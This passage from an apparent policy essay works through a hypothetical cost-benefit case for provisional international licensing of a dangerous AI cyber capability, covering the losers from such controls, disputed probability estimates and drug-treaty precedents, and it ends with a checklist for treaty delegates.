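Members don't know which of the two figures is correct. Provisional licensing limits the loss to $22 billion in either case, so a provisional ban makes sense only if they think the 5% figure is at least roughly 70% likely to be correct.

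The harm finding also takes time. If the committee needs the first six months of the two years to reach it, and nothing restrains the capability until then, the total loss in the high-risk case is about $93 billion, of which about $77 billion comes from those six months. Each month before the finding costs nearly $13 billion, compared with less than $1 billion for each month after it. A treaty secretariat with a limited budget should therefore spend it on reaching the harm finding faster, even if the economists then take longer.

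Drug treaties provide a precedent for acting before the final decision. Under the United Nations' 1971 convention, if a proposal indicates that a drug belongs in one of the two strictest schedules, governments must consider applying the controls provisionally, though they don't have to apply them. Article 3 of the older *Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs* goes further and lets the Commission on Narcotic Drugs require provisional control of a new substance while it decides.

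How much evidence members need before adopting a control depends on the control. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that a duty to register a system with the government often has little downside compared with inaction, whereas rules that prevent developers from deploying certain models in certain ways need careful cost-benefit analysis. That argument supports automatic reporting more than provisional licensing, which here forgoes $8 billion a year before anyone has completed the analysis. Members would accept that cost as insurance. The licensing should last until they vote, because the larger losses would resume if it lapsed during the evaluation.

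### What the sums leave out

The net figures don't show who bears the loss. Suppose five countries with large software industries bear $7 billion of the $8 billion in benefits lost to licensing, but receive only $4 billion of the $24.5 billion in prevented harm because they suffer few attacks. They lose a net $3 billion a year, while the rest of the world gains $19.5 billion. Those five have a reason to opt out even though the control is worthwhile overall.

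The largest AI powers may be less inclined to opt out than this suggests. In Lloyd's payment-system scenario, the United States loses the most, at $1.1 trillion, followed by China at $470 billion. The states best placed to undermine a control on flaw-finding would therefore also lose the most money in such an attack, though smaller economies may find it harder to recover. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that a 2022 ransomware campaign led Costa Rica to declare a national emergency. It adds that firms in a state cut off from advanced models lose both defences and productivity. If licensing excluded a state's defenders, that state could end up worse off even though the global total was positive.

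People with little say over AI may also bear the most harm within each country. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts. The experts judged AI users and the general public the most vulnerable to AI risks, and assigned most of the responsibility for reducing those risks to developers and governments.

Irreversible harm can make the two-year delay much more expensive. Suppose a developer publishes the weights during the evaluation, which cuts the share of harm a ban can prevent from 90% to 30%. In the high-risk case, the ban's value then falls from $153.5 billion a year to $24.5 billion, a loss of $129 billion for each year attackers keep using the published model. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that governments should preserve the option of restraining AI even if they see no need to use it yet. Provisional licensing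 preserves that option only if it also covers publication of the weights.

An average also doesn't show how severe a disaster would be. An expected loss of $20 billion a year here means no loss in nearly every year and a $4 trillion loss in one, rather than the equivalent of a bad hurricane season every year. A government that doubts its country could recover from the $4 trillion loss may reasonably pay more than the average to avoid it.

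**Disagreement over the probability** is the hardest omission to fix. Experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues put the chance that AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks would cause catastrophic harm by 2030 at 21% on average. Spread evenly over five years, that is about 4.6% a year. This gives the high-risk case less support than it appears to, because the category includes biological and autonomous weapons, and the survey counted financial losses as catastrophic from $100 billion, a fortieth the size of the disaster in the example.

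According to a summary on GovAI's *Threat Modeling* page, a cyberattack on the US power grid would be catastrophic only if it blacked out around 100 million people for roughly a week, about 10,000 times more disruption than any recorded cyberattack on a grid has caused. Such an attack therefore seems unlikely, though past attackers didn't have these models.

More elaborate estimates don't necessarily narrow the gap. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) asked nine cybersecurity specialists how AI would change ransomware attacks on small firms. They then asked a language model playing several experts the same questions. The specialists expected a much larger increase in total risk than the model did, in some cases more than ten times as large. They were also less certain when asked to imagine more capable AI. Murray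 and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

Members who can't agree on a probability could use a different test. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) points out that the Rio Declaration, a 1992 UN statement on the environment, tells states not to let scientific uncertainty delay "cost-effective measures" against irreversible damage. A measure is cost-effective if it is the cheapest way to reach a chosen goal, even if no one has shown that its benefits exceed its costs. If members in the example want to prevent at least 60% of the added harm, licensing is the cheaper way, whether the chance of disaster is 0.5% or 5%. If they want to prevent 80%, they need the ban. They would still have to argue over the goal, and a government that thinks disaster is unlikely will want a low one.

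### A checklist for a listing file

A delegate who receives a real file can put these questions to it before the vote:

1. **Harm:** Is it the harm the capability adds to a fixed baseline, with every probability stated per year?
2. **Benefit:** Does the figure include only what depends on the capability, and has someone other than the developer checked it?
3. **Double counting:** Do prevented attacks appear once, as either less harm or more benefit?
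4. **Options:** Does each control have its own estimate of harm prevented and benefit forgone, including the mild controls?
5. **Tipping point:** At what probability of disaster would a different control become the best one, and do credible estimates fall on both sides of it?
6. **Leakage:** How much harm would each control still prevent if a state outside the treaty allowed the capability?
7. **Losers:** Which countries and groups would be worse off, and what does the file offer them?
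8. **Waiting:** Which control applies until the vote, and could anyone do something in the meantime that members can't reverse?
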